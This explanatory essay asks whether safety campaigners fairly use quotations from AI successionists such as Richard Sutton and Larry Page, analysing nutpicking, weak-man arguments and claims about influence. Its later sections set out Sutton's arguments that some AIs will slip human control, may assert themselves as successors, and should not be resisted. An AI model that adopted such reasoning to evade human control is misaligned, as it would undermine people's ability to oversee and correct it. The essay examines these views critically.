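# Are quotations from AI successionists fair evidence about the people who build AI?

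## Succession remarks and how safety advocates use them

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Some well-known technologists have expressed this view, or seemed to, in essays, talks, social media posts and private conversation. Groups that campaign to pause or restrict advanced AI repeat these statements, usually to show the public or legislators what some of the people building the technology want from it. Critics object that the speakers are a fringe, that some are joking, that some of the quotations are secondhand, and that the quotations therefore caricature the people who build AI. The campaigners answer that several of the speakers are powerful and mean what they say.

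A "succession remark" is any statement that someone quotes as a sign of successionism, whether or not the speaker holds that view. The definition has to be broad because much of the dispute is over whether particular speakers are successionists.

### Desirable, acceptable, inevitable

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why successionist ideas spread, defines successionist ideologies as those that frame humanity's replacement "not as a catastrophe, but as some combination of desirable, heroic, or inevitable outcome". A person can hold one of these views without the others, and quotations often leave unclear which one the speaker holds. Someone who finds replacement desirable wants it to happen. Someone who finds it acceptable may not want it, but denies that it would be a great loss. Someone who finds it inevitable is making a forecast and may dread the outcome,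 so belief in inevitability alone does not make anyone a successionist under Kulveit's definition.

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the first two attitudes in a passage that appears in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025). Torres calls the claim that our species should be replaced "pro-extinctionism", and the claim that it "doesn't much matter whether our species survives once posthumanity arrives" "extinction neutralism". Torres places various Silicon Valley figures on a spectrum between the two. This is reasonable, but it means that readers can learn little about any one person from a label for the whole spectrum.

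People also accept succession to different degrees. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from longtermist utilitarianism, the position that the goal is to maximise total welfare over the very long run, whoever or whatever enjoys it. The essay argues that a consistent holder of this position has no built-in preference for a future dominated by humans over one dominated by AIs. But it also calls human extinction a terrible outcome for the people alive when it occurs. Quoting only the first claim would make someone who regards the death of everyone now living as a moral disaster seem indifferent to it.

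Claims that succession is inevitable are harder to separate in practice from claims that it is desirable, because both can be used to argue for going ahead. If the outcome is fixed, resistance looks pointless and the remaining decision is whether to get there first. Kulveit gives an example from Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten "this technological revolution" or leave others to start it. That is a recommendation as well as a forecast, but it does not mention replacing humanity. Kulveit lists it among the raw materials from which people could assemble a successionist outlook, not as an example of that outlook. He also accuses successionists of sliding between the modest position that some form of succession may one day happen and even be desirable and the much bolder one that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents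 them are good. A campaigner can also confuse the two, by quoting someone's modest position as proof that they hold the bold one.

Several related ideas use vocabulary similar to that of successionism. Transhumanists want to improve or re-engineer human beings, for instance by extending lifespans or enhancing intelligence, and they can still hold that people should remain in charge of whatever comes next. The distinction is less clear for someone who wants humans to merge with machines, who may or may not think that anything human would survive. A handover of decision-making authority to AI, whether by choice or by drift, need not involve anybody's extinction. "Replace" can also refer to jobs. The campaign essay Keep the Future Human argues that companies pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) because it "can directly, one-for-one,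 replace workers". An executive who says the same is talking about employment. Most people who warn that AI might kill everyone do so because they don't want that to happen.

### Who the campaigners are

Safety advocates are people and groups who campaign to pause, slow or restrict advanced AI because they fear a catastrophe. Most of their demands concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. PauseAI, a movement founded by Joep Meindertsma, calls on governments "to enforce a worldwide pause on the race to superintelligence". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, sponsors a statement demanding a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* sets two conditions for lifting it, broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable,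 and strong public support. The institute also seeks ordinary regulation. Hardin (2026), in *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign*, announced up to $8 million of advertising in favour of federal and state safety rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and ControlAI also oppose building superintelligence under present conditions.

Little of the case for a pause rests on succession remarks. The PauseAI flyer that calls for one cites experts who warn of extinction and the unsolved problem of controlling AI systems. Such warnings raise the question of why people would build something they say might kill them. Succession remarks offer part of an answer, and this is where campaigners tend to use them.

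### Nutpicking, and three things a quotation can claim

The fault that critics see here is usually called nutpicking, which means presenting the most extreme members of a group as typical of it. Barry Popik's *Nutpicking (nut + nitpicking/cherry-picking)* gives the example of a reporter who goes to a rally of hundreds and covers the one sign with a swastika on it. It traces the word to the American political blogger Kevin Drum, in the *Washington Monthly* of 11 August 2006. According to *Move over, Godwin*, a forum post from the same month, critics of liberal blogs had begun picking random reader comments from sites such as Daily Kos and the Huffington Post to discredit the blogs themselves. Drum held a contest to name the practice, and "nutpicking" won. The post also reports "Drum's Law", under which anyone who has to nutpick to prove a point has proved himself wrong. TheWash (2006), in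 *Nutpicking*, a post on the site MetaFilter, observed that both the right and the left nutpicked.

The 2006 complaint had a particular basis. Almost anyone could post a comment on those blogs, so a deranged comment was poor evidence about the people who ran them. That reason does not carry over to a remark by the co-founder of Google or by a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The other half of the complaint does carry over, since an eminent person can be just as untypical as an anonymous one. (A related fault, attacking a weak man, consists of treating a real but poor version of an opposing view as if it were the best or the usual one.)

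Whether a quotation is nutpicking therefore depends on the claim it supports. The claim that some AI builders are successionists (an existence claim) requires only one clear and sincere statement. Quotations alone cannot establish that many or most builders are successionists (a prevalence claim), because they do not show how many people disagree or have never considered the matter. The claim that people with power over AI hold the view, whatever their number (an influence claim), requires evidence that the speaker means it and has that power.

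Journalists and essayists have made both of the stronger claims, about prevalence and about influence. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* describes a dangerous form of pro-extinctionism as "fairly widespread within Silicon Valley", then turns to powerful individuals and names Larry Page of Google. Page's example may support the claim about influence, but he is only one person and so adds little to the claim about prevalence. A *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, separates the two claims, saying that successionism is "a niche position in the AI world but includes influential believers". Landymore's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier similarly told Price that few people hold the view, but that they occupy influential positions.

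### Krueger's evidence in Ottawa

The AI researcher David Krueger referred to succession remarks when he testified to the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he is responding to the suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction as a publicity stunt. He calls that demonstrably false, since the concerns are decades older than the companies. He says the chief executives are a few years away from building something that scares them, and that they would like something to defuse the race but do not believe anything can. They continue, he says, because they think somebody else will build it if they do not, and because they want to make a great deal of money. He attributes a further motive only to "some people", who "want to see humanity replaced by AI" and regard this as the natural next step in evolution. He adds that "there are many public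 comments to this effect from various people within the industry", and calls the attitude incredibly antisocial.

The attitude Krueger describes is the strongest of the three, since these people want humans to be replaced, and the reference to evolution hints that this is inevitable. Read literally, his remark is an existence claim. "Many" refers to comments, and a few talkative people can make many comments, but a committee member listening to live testimony could easily think he meant many people. The context also suggests an influence claim, because Krueger is explaining why companies race, and the private hopes of engineers with no say over company strategy would not explain that. He named no speaker in the passage, so his listeners could not judge from it how senior these people were or how seriously they spoke.

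He argues that the race could not continue at anything like its current pace without computer chips and energy for data centres, so he proposes restricting access to both. Those restrictions would work equally well against people who race out of greed or fear. The succession remark makes voluntary restraint look less likely, but the case for chip controls does not depend on it.

*The Compendium*, in which Leahy, Alfour and colleagues argue at length against racing to AGI, makes a broader claim about motive, attributing the race to ideologically motivated individuals. This is a claim about influence, but ideology is a wider category than successionism. Someone who expects AI to cure every disease under human direction may be as ideological as someone who hopes it will supersede us.

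### A "fringe" in a declaration, a question in a book's supplement

The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of a meeting in New Orleans that January, contains one sentence on the subject: "An influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." This is a clear claim that a small group has influence, but it identifies nobody whose influence a reader could check.

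In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the phrase "altering or replacing" puts transhumanists and successionists into one fringe. The surrounding paragraph describes a "race to replace" in which people lose their roles as creators and caregivers, then most jobs and decision-making positions. Within a few lines, "replace" covers three different things, which are the loss of work, a handover of authority and the end of the species. A reader could reasonably infer that companies automating office work are already moving toward the outcome the fringe openly wants. That may be what the drafters believe, but the sentence about the fringe is not evidence for it. The declaration's policy conclusion is milder than its language, since the better path it describes consists of "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" that add to human abilities. Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on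 AI* (2026) reports that 83% of Americans polled agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, a view someone can share without any opinion on how many technologists reject it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, they answer readers' questions, including *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* They first concede that most people don't raise this objection, then attribute to "some top AI researchers and executives" the opinion that humanity's absence might improve the world. As evidence, they quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton, marking an omission, and a *New York Times* account of what Page once said to Elon Musk.

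The word "some" makes this a claim that such people exist, and "top" adds that they are influential. The weakest part is the summary that introduces the quotations. It presents a world without us as better, and therefore desirable. Sutton, as quoted, asks whether it would be "so bad" if humans were not the final form of intelligence, which expresses acceptance rather than desire. The Page story is closer to the summary, but it is secondhand.

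Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to successionism with an argument, although they say the topic does not seem important to their core case. They argue that someone who cares about non-human minds should also want to back off from building superintelligence for the foreseeable future, because one built in haste might not be conscious, and even a conscious one would probably not fill the universe with minds worth having. They openly acknowledge how much they share with successionists. "We endorse the idea of one day building new minds that surpass humanity", they write, which would pass for a succession remark if quoted alone, but the same sentence goes on to condemn killing everyone who stands in the way.

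### Succession remarks in a long list of warnings

ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders* compiles more than ninety quotations from over forty speakers, each with a date and a link to the source, and adds no commentary. Most of the quotations are warnings. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic appear because they have said that AI could go catastrophically wrong. ControlAI uses these warnings to support its campaign against superintelligence and does not suggest that either man would welcome a catastrophe.

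Two entries come close to successionism. Sutton says we should prepare for, but not fear, an "inevitable succession from humanity to AI". Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, wrote that if AIs took the place of an extinct humanity, "Moral value would switch substrate, not vanish." ControlAI also quotes his preceding sentence, in which he says this would be bad for existing biological minds, so readers can see that he is calling the outcome less than a total catastrophe and is not recommending it.

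Other entries use the language of succession without endorsing it. The investor David Sacks calls AGI "a potential successor species", but he contrasts it with AI as "a wonderful tool for the betterment of humanity", and in a second quotation he finds devotion to AGI "a little bit cultish and weird". The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach predicts that human minds would probably not play an important role after a singularity, a point at which AI progress runs beyond human control. He doesn't say in the entry whether he would mind. The Sutton and Barnett entries make the page adequate support for the claim that successionists exist. The page doesn't support the claim that they are common, because ControlAI chose the speakers, and even in that selection far more people fear the outcome than seem at ease with it.

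## The charge, the reply and the logic of extreme examples

The general charge against safety advocates is that a list of accurate quotations can still give a false picture of an industry, because whoever compiles the list chooses whom to quote. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, seldom seem to put the charge that way. When the quotations concern them, they are more likely to deny holding the view at all.

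Truthdig collects three such denials from the online movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wears the e/acc label and posted that it "is not 'replace humans with robots'". The movement's newsletter writers asked themselves whether they wanted to get rid of humans and answered, "No. Human flourishing is one of our core values!" The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the "techno-capital machine", meaning technology and markets working together, is "not anti-human". None of them uses the word "nutpicking" in these statements or accuses anyone of quoting selectively. But if they are right about e/acc, anyone who presents it as a movement to replace people has misdescribed it.

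Other critics object to safety advocates on different grounds. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* accuses prestigious news outlets of spreading panic about AI. Dossier, in an attack on both Anthropic and its opponents, describes "AI safety" as a cover for control over who may build what. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, gathered over 10,000 posts from X, most of them hostile to people who warn about AI, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. His examples include calling effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR, which evaluates AI systems. These complaints are about motives and allies, but Johnston found the posts by searching for keywords, so he could have missed complaints about quotation if he did not search for them.

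One observer from neither camp does object to the choice of speakers, though in a different argument. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* is about Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The article calls Coxon a "junior researcher", suggests that he and a colleague may be "mere foot soldiers", and complains that the press hardly asked why anyone should take their word. It concedes that nobody could say this of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. These quotations warn of extinction, but the objection would apply equally to a junior engineer who welcomed it. Coxon's sentence is also a claim about what AI developers in general believe, which one witness could not establish however senior he was.

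### Four complaints under one name

A critic who calls a remark about AI succession unfair evidence may mean that the speaker is marginal, that he was joking, that somebody else reported his words, or that he was predicting succession, not approving of it. These objections need different answers, but people who argue about the quotations often answer one as if that settled the others.

The charge that a speaker is marginal concerns his place in a group. The quotation may be accurate and the speaker serious, but the critic disputes how far anyone can generalise from him. Only a count of opinions, or evidence about who holds power, can settle that.

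Whether a remark was a joke depends on what the speaker meant. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who leads e/acc, posts as "Beff Jezos", a play on the name of Amazon's founder, and a reader may reasonably wonder how much else on the account is a joke. But a comic name does not make every post a joke, and one of his replies reads as sincere. In December 2022 someone asked him on X whether the consciousness that e/acc hopes to preserve need not be human. According to Truthdig, he replied "Yes. Correct", and added that he was working on moving consciousness into inorganic matter.

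When a remark is secondhand, as Larry Page's is, the doubt is whether the listener remembered it correctly. Page's wealth and position have no bearing on that. Showing that he is powerful therefore answers the objection that he is marginal, but not the objection that his remark is hearsay.

Predicting an outcome and approving of it are easy to confuse because people can use the same words for both. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told an audience at Harvard that there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he added that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

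A quotation can also mislead because of the quotations around it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* includes Andreessen's statement that we "will always be the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". Kulveit uses it to illustrate a taste for power and conquest, which he considers one of the ingredients of successionism. On its own, the sentence is the opposite of what a successionist would say, but a reader who skims the quotations could easily mistake Andreessen for a successionist.

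### The reply from influence

Advocates generally answer the complaint about marginality by arguing that a few powerful believers matter more than many powerless ones. Truthdig makes this argument about Page, pointing out that Google owns DeepMind, which is trying to build superintelligent machines. The Future of Life Institute makes the same argument with the phrase "influential fringe". A commenter under Kulveit's essay goes further and calls people in the AI industry who openly want to replace humanity "a danger to the human race", without asking how many there are.

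The reply has force. A poll gives everyone's opinion equal weight, but a small number of executives, directors and investors decide whether a company trains or releases a larger model. If one of them would be content to see humanity replaced, it is little reassurance that most of the staff would not be.

But even when a speaker is sincere and powerful, his belief has influence only if it affects how he uses his power. Power can also be hard to judge. Page stepped down as chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2019, but kept his board seat and a large share of the votes. He could probably help block or force a major decision, which is different from directing DeepMind's research.

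Advocates tend to skip the question of whether the belief changes what people do, and their argument is weakest there. Krueger testified that even chief executives who are scared of what they are building keep racing. If people who dread the outcome race just as hard as people who would welcome it, then successionism does little to explain the race. The belief might matter more at particular moments, such as when governments offer a verifiable international pause. An executive who dreads extinction has a reason to accept the pause, while a colleague who thinks AI is humanity's rightful heir may not. This is plausible, but a quotation from a dinner party or a podcast cannot establish it.

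Kulveit describes a less direct influence. He argues that successionist ideologies give people "moral cover for what would otherwise be recognized as evil". In his account, people who work on AI know the arguments that it is dangerous but also want to think of themselves as heroes, and a theory in which replacement is good relieves the strain between the two. The ideas could then matter even if the people who invented them aren't in charge of anything. One reader doubted this and suggested that most successionists never feel the strain, because they assume from the start that progress is good. Kulveit's account is a psychological hypothesis, and he gives no measurements that would decide between it and the reader's explanation.

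An advocate who relies on the reply from influence also gives up the claim that successionism is common, but writers don't always keep to this. Landymore begins by saying that "the people leading the AI industry" do not have readers' best interests at heart, then says that "some of them" are fairly comfortable with humanity's subjugation or extinction. The evidence that follows concerns only some of them, but a reader who stops after the first sentence will come away with a claim about all of them.

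### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

Philosophers of argument have described what goes wrong when someone generalises from a poor specimen. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin start with the familiar straw man fallacy. A critic attributes to an opponent a position that is easier to attack than the one he holds, refutes it, and claims to have refuted his actual position. Anyone can find the misattribution by looking up what the opponent said.

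Talisse and Aikin then describe the selection form of the straw man, which fact-checking would not catch. Many people defend a position, some well and some badly. The critic picks one of the bad defenders, reports his argument accurately, refutes it, and concludes that the position itself has been refuted. Every statement about the chosen defender is true. The mistake is the unstated assumption that nobody has a better argument.

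Aikin and John Casey, in *Straw Men, Weak Men, and Hollow Men* (2011), gave the selection form its shorter name, the weak man, and added a third figure, the hollow man. This is an opponent the critic has invented, usually introduced with a phrase such as "some say". They also point out that none of these moves is always a fallacy. A critic can reasonably answer a weak argument that a minister is about to act on, provided the critic does not claim to have answered the strong ones too.

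The complaints about succession remarks fit these categories fairly well. Treating a joke as a creed, or a forecast as a wish, produces a straw man, because the speaker did not hold the position the quotation assigns to him. Treating a sincere but untypical speaker as the voice of his profession produces a weak man. Hollow men are harder to identify. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a written version of the lecture that gives his own views and not the company's, Ball says that people whisper the consensus, if they voice it at all, and more often leave it unsaid. Outsiders can't easily tell such a view from one that nobody holds, though Ball may be well placed to know the difference.

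There is one important way in which the theory does not fit. Talisse and Aikin are concerned with people who try to refute a position. Campaigners seldom quote Sutton or Page in order to refute an argument for building AI. They do it to tell the public something about the people who build it, and the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. This person builds AI.
2. This person would accept the replacement of humanity.
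3. So the people who build AI would accept it.
4. So nobody should trust them to build it.

The inference from the second line to the third treats a part as if it were the whole, which makes the argument nutpicking. The inference from the third line to the fourth judges a project by the character of the people behind it. That is a good way to decide whether to rely on a company's promise to be careful, though a bad way to decide whether a scientific claim is true. An advocate who could prove the third line would therefore have a serious case.

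The theory also assumes that a critic can find the best version of the opposing view and compare it with the one he has attacked. Neither side in this dispute finds that easy. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that they want to engage with critics who accuse them of destroying the world, but that "no single text" unifies the AI safety community. A campaigner could say the same about successionists. The problem is worse for AI builders in general, who share an occupation but no doctrine, so there is no best version of their view to look up. Anyone who wants to say what they believe has to find out what most of them think.

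Scott Alexander's essay *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014) explains why people object to weak men even when the critic has been careful. He starts with an online quarrel in which one woman writes that she hates people who frivolously diagnose themselves with autism. Another woman, who diagnosed herself after a lot of research, takes offence, although the description plainly does not fit her. Alexander argues that attacks on the worst members of a category change how people see the whole category, so the better members have reason to defend themselves. He then asks readers to imagine a Jewish man in tsarist Russia whose neighbours keep repeating a true story about a Jew who killed a Christian child. The man would be right to be afraid even though nobody says that all Jews are murderers.

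In the same way, accurate quotations from successionists can together suggest that the view is common among people who build AI, without anyone claiming that it is. A reader who sees a new quotation every week will probably draw that conclusion even if each post says "some", though this would need to be tested by experiment. The analogy is limited because AI executives are not a persecuted minority and can correct the record. If the argument ruled out every true report of a group member's bad behaviour, it would be wrong, because it would protect the powerful as much as the weak. It works best as a reason to name the speaker of each remark, so that readers are less likely to blame the whole group.

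### One remark, three claims

Richard Sutton's position shows how much the fairness of a quotation depends on how an advocate uses it. Truthdig quotes him as writing that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist the succession. He has said such things openly, and he was giving advice as well as making a forecast, so three of the four complaints carry little weight. The remaining complaint is that he is not typical of the people who build AI.

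If an advocate quotes Sutton to show that some AI researchers are successionists, it does not matter that he is atypical, because he is an AI researcher and he says that people should accept succession. A critic who answers "nutpicking" is disputing a claim about AI researchers in general, which the advocate did not make. To refute the advocate's actual claim, the critic would have to show that Sutton meant something else, for instance that he expects humans to continue to live comfortably alongside their successors.

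If the advocate instead writes "AI researchers want to replace us" and cites Sutton as proof, the charge succeeds. More names would help little. Truthdig adds the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, both eminent, but it chose them because of their views. If there were 50,000 AI researchers, ten genuine successionists would show that at least one researcher in 5,000 holds the view. The true share might be a hundred times higher, and the ten quotations would look the same. The claim also doesn't specify "some" or "most", and many readers will assume "most".

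A claim about influence has to rest on what Sutton can do. He shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, a way of training systems by reward that the leading companies use on their models. His opinions about where the field is going probably reach many people at those companies. But he does not run any of the companies that build the largest models, and he cannot order one of them to continue or stop. The quotation is therefore decent evidence that researchers listen to successionist views, but poor evidence that those views guide corporate decisions. The same words from the chief executive of a leading laboratory would be much stronger evidence about those decisions.

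### When a group disowns its awkward members

Groups that complain of nutpicking can make the opposite mistake. The philosopher Antony Flew described a Scotsman who reads about a terrible crime in England and declares that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day he reads about a worse one, committed by a man from Aberdeen. Instead of admitting he was wrong, he says that no *true* Scotsman would do it. He has replaced a claim about how people from Scotland behave with one that is true by definition, so no crime committed in Aberdeen could count against it.

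Someone makes this mistake about AI if they say that Sutton is not really an AI builder because real AI builders want to help people. Building AI is an occupation, so people count as AI builders because of their work, whatever they believe. Saying that Sutton is a distinguished AI researcher with whom most of his colleagues disagree is a different claim. It accepts that some AI builders hold his view but disputes that the view is common, and a survey could show it to be false.

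A movement such as e/acc is a harder case, because people join it by sharing its ideas, and its members can fairly say that somebody has misunderstood those ideas. But Tan and the newsletter cannot dismiss Verdon that way, since he leads the movement. Truthdig also quotes another issue of the newsletter as saying that e/acc "isn't human-centric", and that consciousness is good as long as it is flourishing. The two issues do not flatly contradict each other, since a person can be fond of humans and still not insist that the future belong to them. The denials are credible if they mean that e/acc does not want to be rid of people, but much less convincing if they mean that it would not accept a future without them.

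Torres, who wrote the Truthdig article, suggests that the denials "might just be marketing". That is possible, and public relations would explain the difference in tone. But if every admission counts as candour and every denial as marketing, nothing a member of e/acc says could count in his favour, and Torres would be committing the no-true-Scotsman fallacy in reverse. It would be better to look for evidence that does not depend on trusting anyone's sincerity, such as whether members argued with Verdon about this before outsiders began to quote him, and whether they support any measure that would keep humans in charge, even one that slows development. A disavowal that requires a sacrifice deserves more weight than one that appears only after an embarrassing quotation has spread.

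### Torres's quotations from longtermists

Torres also extends the charge of wanting human extinction far beyond the successionists, to people who see themselves as defending humanity. The Truthdig article argues that longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, use "humanity" to mean our species and any posthuman descendants. On that definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without "human extinction" having occurred. This observation is useful because a sincere promise to prevent human extinction may not cover what most listeners think it covers.

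Torres goes further and concludes that longtermists are mostly indifferent to the end of our species. Part of the evidence is a passage in which the philosopher Toby Ord writes that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy" and, as Torres quotes it, imagines "us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Transformation is not obviously the same as replacement, and it need not involve anybody's death. Torres links the two by predicting that posthumans would marginalise or eliminate those who stayed as they were. Ord doesn't predict this in the quoted words, and he could reasonably make the same complaint as a misquoted accelerationist.

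Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, extends the argument to the heads of AI companies. Torres objects that the word "successionism" spares too many people from criticism, since much of Silicon Valley rejects replacement by independent machines but hopes that humans will merge with machines or upload their minds. Torres counts Sam Altman and Dario Amodei among the "pro-extinctionists" who are not AI successionists, while granting that Amodei "would probably never publicly say" that our species should die out. The classification rests on Torres's argument that posthumans would find ordinary humans useless and expensive to keep, so coexistence could not last, and people who want posthumans are therefore in effect working for our extinction.

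The argument about what posthumans would do may be correct, but it does not show what Amodei wants, because people often fail to see, or refuse to believe, where their plans will lead. An accelerationist could use the same method to claim that campaigners for a pause want people to die of the diseases that AI would have cured. Dossier comes close to this when it concludes from proposals to limit computing power that their sponsors believe "ordinary people cannot be trusted with their personal sovereignty".

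Torres also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, based on his remark that we may be "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. The website of Yudkowsky's own book quotes Sutton and Page, so anyone who thinks Torres has treated him unfairly has a reason to check how carefully Yudkowsky treated them.

### Ammunition

Some of the frankest criticism comes from people who are worried about AI. One example is a long comment under Kulveit's essay, which another reader attributes to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The commenter agrees that ideas can spread for reasons unconnected with their truth, but he voted against the post. He calls it "bad form to psychologize one's political opponents" before answering their arguments, and says that one could write much the same essay about why people believe in AI safety. He compares Kulveit's choice of example to a textbook on cognitive bias that keeps using Republicans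 as its illustration. He also calls the essay a "new weapon", more sophisticated than calling doomers neurotic, in a conflict where each side already explains the other's beliefs as symptoms.

He argues that one can quote successionists accurately and still treat them as patients. He does not accuse Kulveit of nutpicking. Kulveit could answer that he put several counterarguments in an appendix and said openly that he was studying how the ideas spread. In a reply that is evidently his own, Kulveit says that he has similar worries about the spread of belief in doom, and that readers get lost without a concrete case. He accepts that he should have used several examples instead of one.

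Other readers took up the military language. One spent an hour turning Kulveit's counterarguments into slogans, including "AI Replacement is Literally Fascism". This reader then remembered the warning about escalation and felt "kinda bad" about making ammunition. Another saw no reason to feel bad, arguing that survival requires winning, winning requires fighting, and fighting requires good ammunition. A third warned that blunt, catchy phrases can polarise people.

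The defence of using these quotations as ammunition is hard to dismiss if one believes, as many of these readers do, that everyone's life is at stake. But it assumes that the slogans work. If a campaigner tells a legislator that AI companies want humanity gone, and can cite only a professor and an old argument at a party, the companies' lobbyists can easily rebut the claim. It is less exciting to say that a few people with standing in the field have said they would accept our replacement, but that claim is much harder to rebut.

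## Statements published under the speaker's own name

When someone publishes a view or states it in a recorded interview, anyone can check a quotation against its source, and the speaker can later withdraw the view. Sutton has had more than ten years to withdraw his. He discussed sharing the world with powerful AI at a conference in January 2015 and was still urging people to embrace it in February 2026. The record therefore includes his reasons and conditions as well as the sentences campaigners like to quote.

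### Sharing power with machines

The 2015 conference took place in Puerto Rico. The slides are on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which now campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. In *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton put the chance that people will eventually build human-level AI at about 90%, and the chance that they will do it by 2040 at 50%. He expected economic incentives to drive the work and thought nobody was likely to succeed in forbidding it, because there was "too much value, too many independent actors".

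He called sharing power the hard problem and told his audience that many of them were trying to make slavery work. He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. He argued that slavery is wrong and also fails in the long run, so people who make superintelligent slaves will end up with superintelligent adversaries. Instead, he proposed accepting that some AIs will be outside human control and will compete and cooperate with us, as other people do. Society would need legal, political and cultural mechanisms to make sure this worked out well. He said "conventional humans" would inevitably matter less, and he advised his listeners to lose their sense of entitlement.

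The slides propose coexistence and do not mention humans dying out. But the argument about slavery has a gap. By Sutton's own definition, a machine that wants to do what we ask is not a slave, and alignment research (the attempt to give AI systems the goals their makers intend) aims to build such machines. The argument also gives no one a reason to build a superintelligence, since people who never build one enslave nobody.

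Sutton gave three talks on the subject within six weeks in 2023. *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*, a Korean blog post by fishpoint that reproduces his list of talks, summarises the one from May. Sutton traced the fear of AI to a history in which strong tribes enslaved or slaughtered weak ones, so that people now expect the same from machines. He disagreed that we must therefore control AI so that it serves only human interests.

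In June Sutton spoke at a University of Toronto conference. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton said people with different goals manage to live together, and that some AIs, though not systems such as self-driving cars, could have similar freedom. He suggested that AIs held down in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as our successors, and he wanted people to celebrate the AIs' achievements as an extension of our civilisation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who shared the stage, objected to thinking about intelligence in terms of dominance. He said that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed that the aim was to avoid dominance.

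Agüera y Arcas's reassurance about history is hard to accept. As the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has pointed out, humans have driven hundreds of other species extinct, largely by accident. Agüera y Arcas may be nearly right if "exterminating" means deliberate killing, but a species that disappears because somebody else wanted its habitat is no better off.

The July talk, "AI Succession", was a keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Journalists have taken their best-known quotations from Sutton from that month, including his statement that we should not resist succession. The Toronto talk suggests he may have meant that people should stop trying to keep AIs as servants, which is much milder advice than accepting their own deaths. But in July he also said that AIs could "displace us from existence", so he can't fairly object if listeners take his advice to cover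 that outcome too.

### The argument from inevitability

Sutton gave his fullest explanation in a 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript that accompanies Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, he says that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable" and gives four reasons:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
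2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

In 2015 he gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would never arrive. By 2025 he called all four steps "clear and sure to happen", although he also described the conclusion as "sort of inevitable".

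Patel accepted all four steps, but safety advocates would dispute the first. The pause they demand requires governments to agree about only one activity, and governments have sometimes done that without agreeing about how to run the world, as when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Sutton could answer, as his slides suggest, that AI is worth far more to its makers than those chemicals were to theirs. That may be true, but a pause would still be possible, though difficult. The fourth step is also weaker than it sounds. Intelligence helps people gain power, but so do numbers, weapons and legal authority, and the most intelligent people in a country seldom run it.

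Quotations often omit half of Sutton's conclusion, which is that either AIs or augmented humans will take over. He seems to regard the boundary between the two as blurred. In the University of Alberta's *Unexpected insights from an AI rock star*, he wonders what would happen if we could digitise people and restore them from a backup after they died, perhaps a thousand times. Someone could accept his whole four-step argument and expect the future to belong to people like that. That would still be succession in Sutton's sense, but it isn't what most readers picture when they hear that AI will replace us.

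None of this shows that succession would be good, and Sutton said there could be "good outcomes as well as less good outcomes, bad outcomes". He gave separate reasons for thinking positively about it. He said that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that creating intelligence would complete that effort. He also described it as one of four great stages of the universe. Stars formed from dust, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things that can design others. He thought we could choose whether to regard these designed things as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

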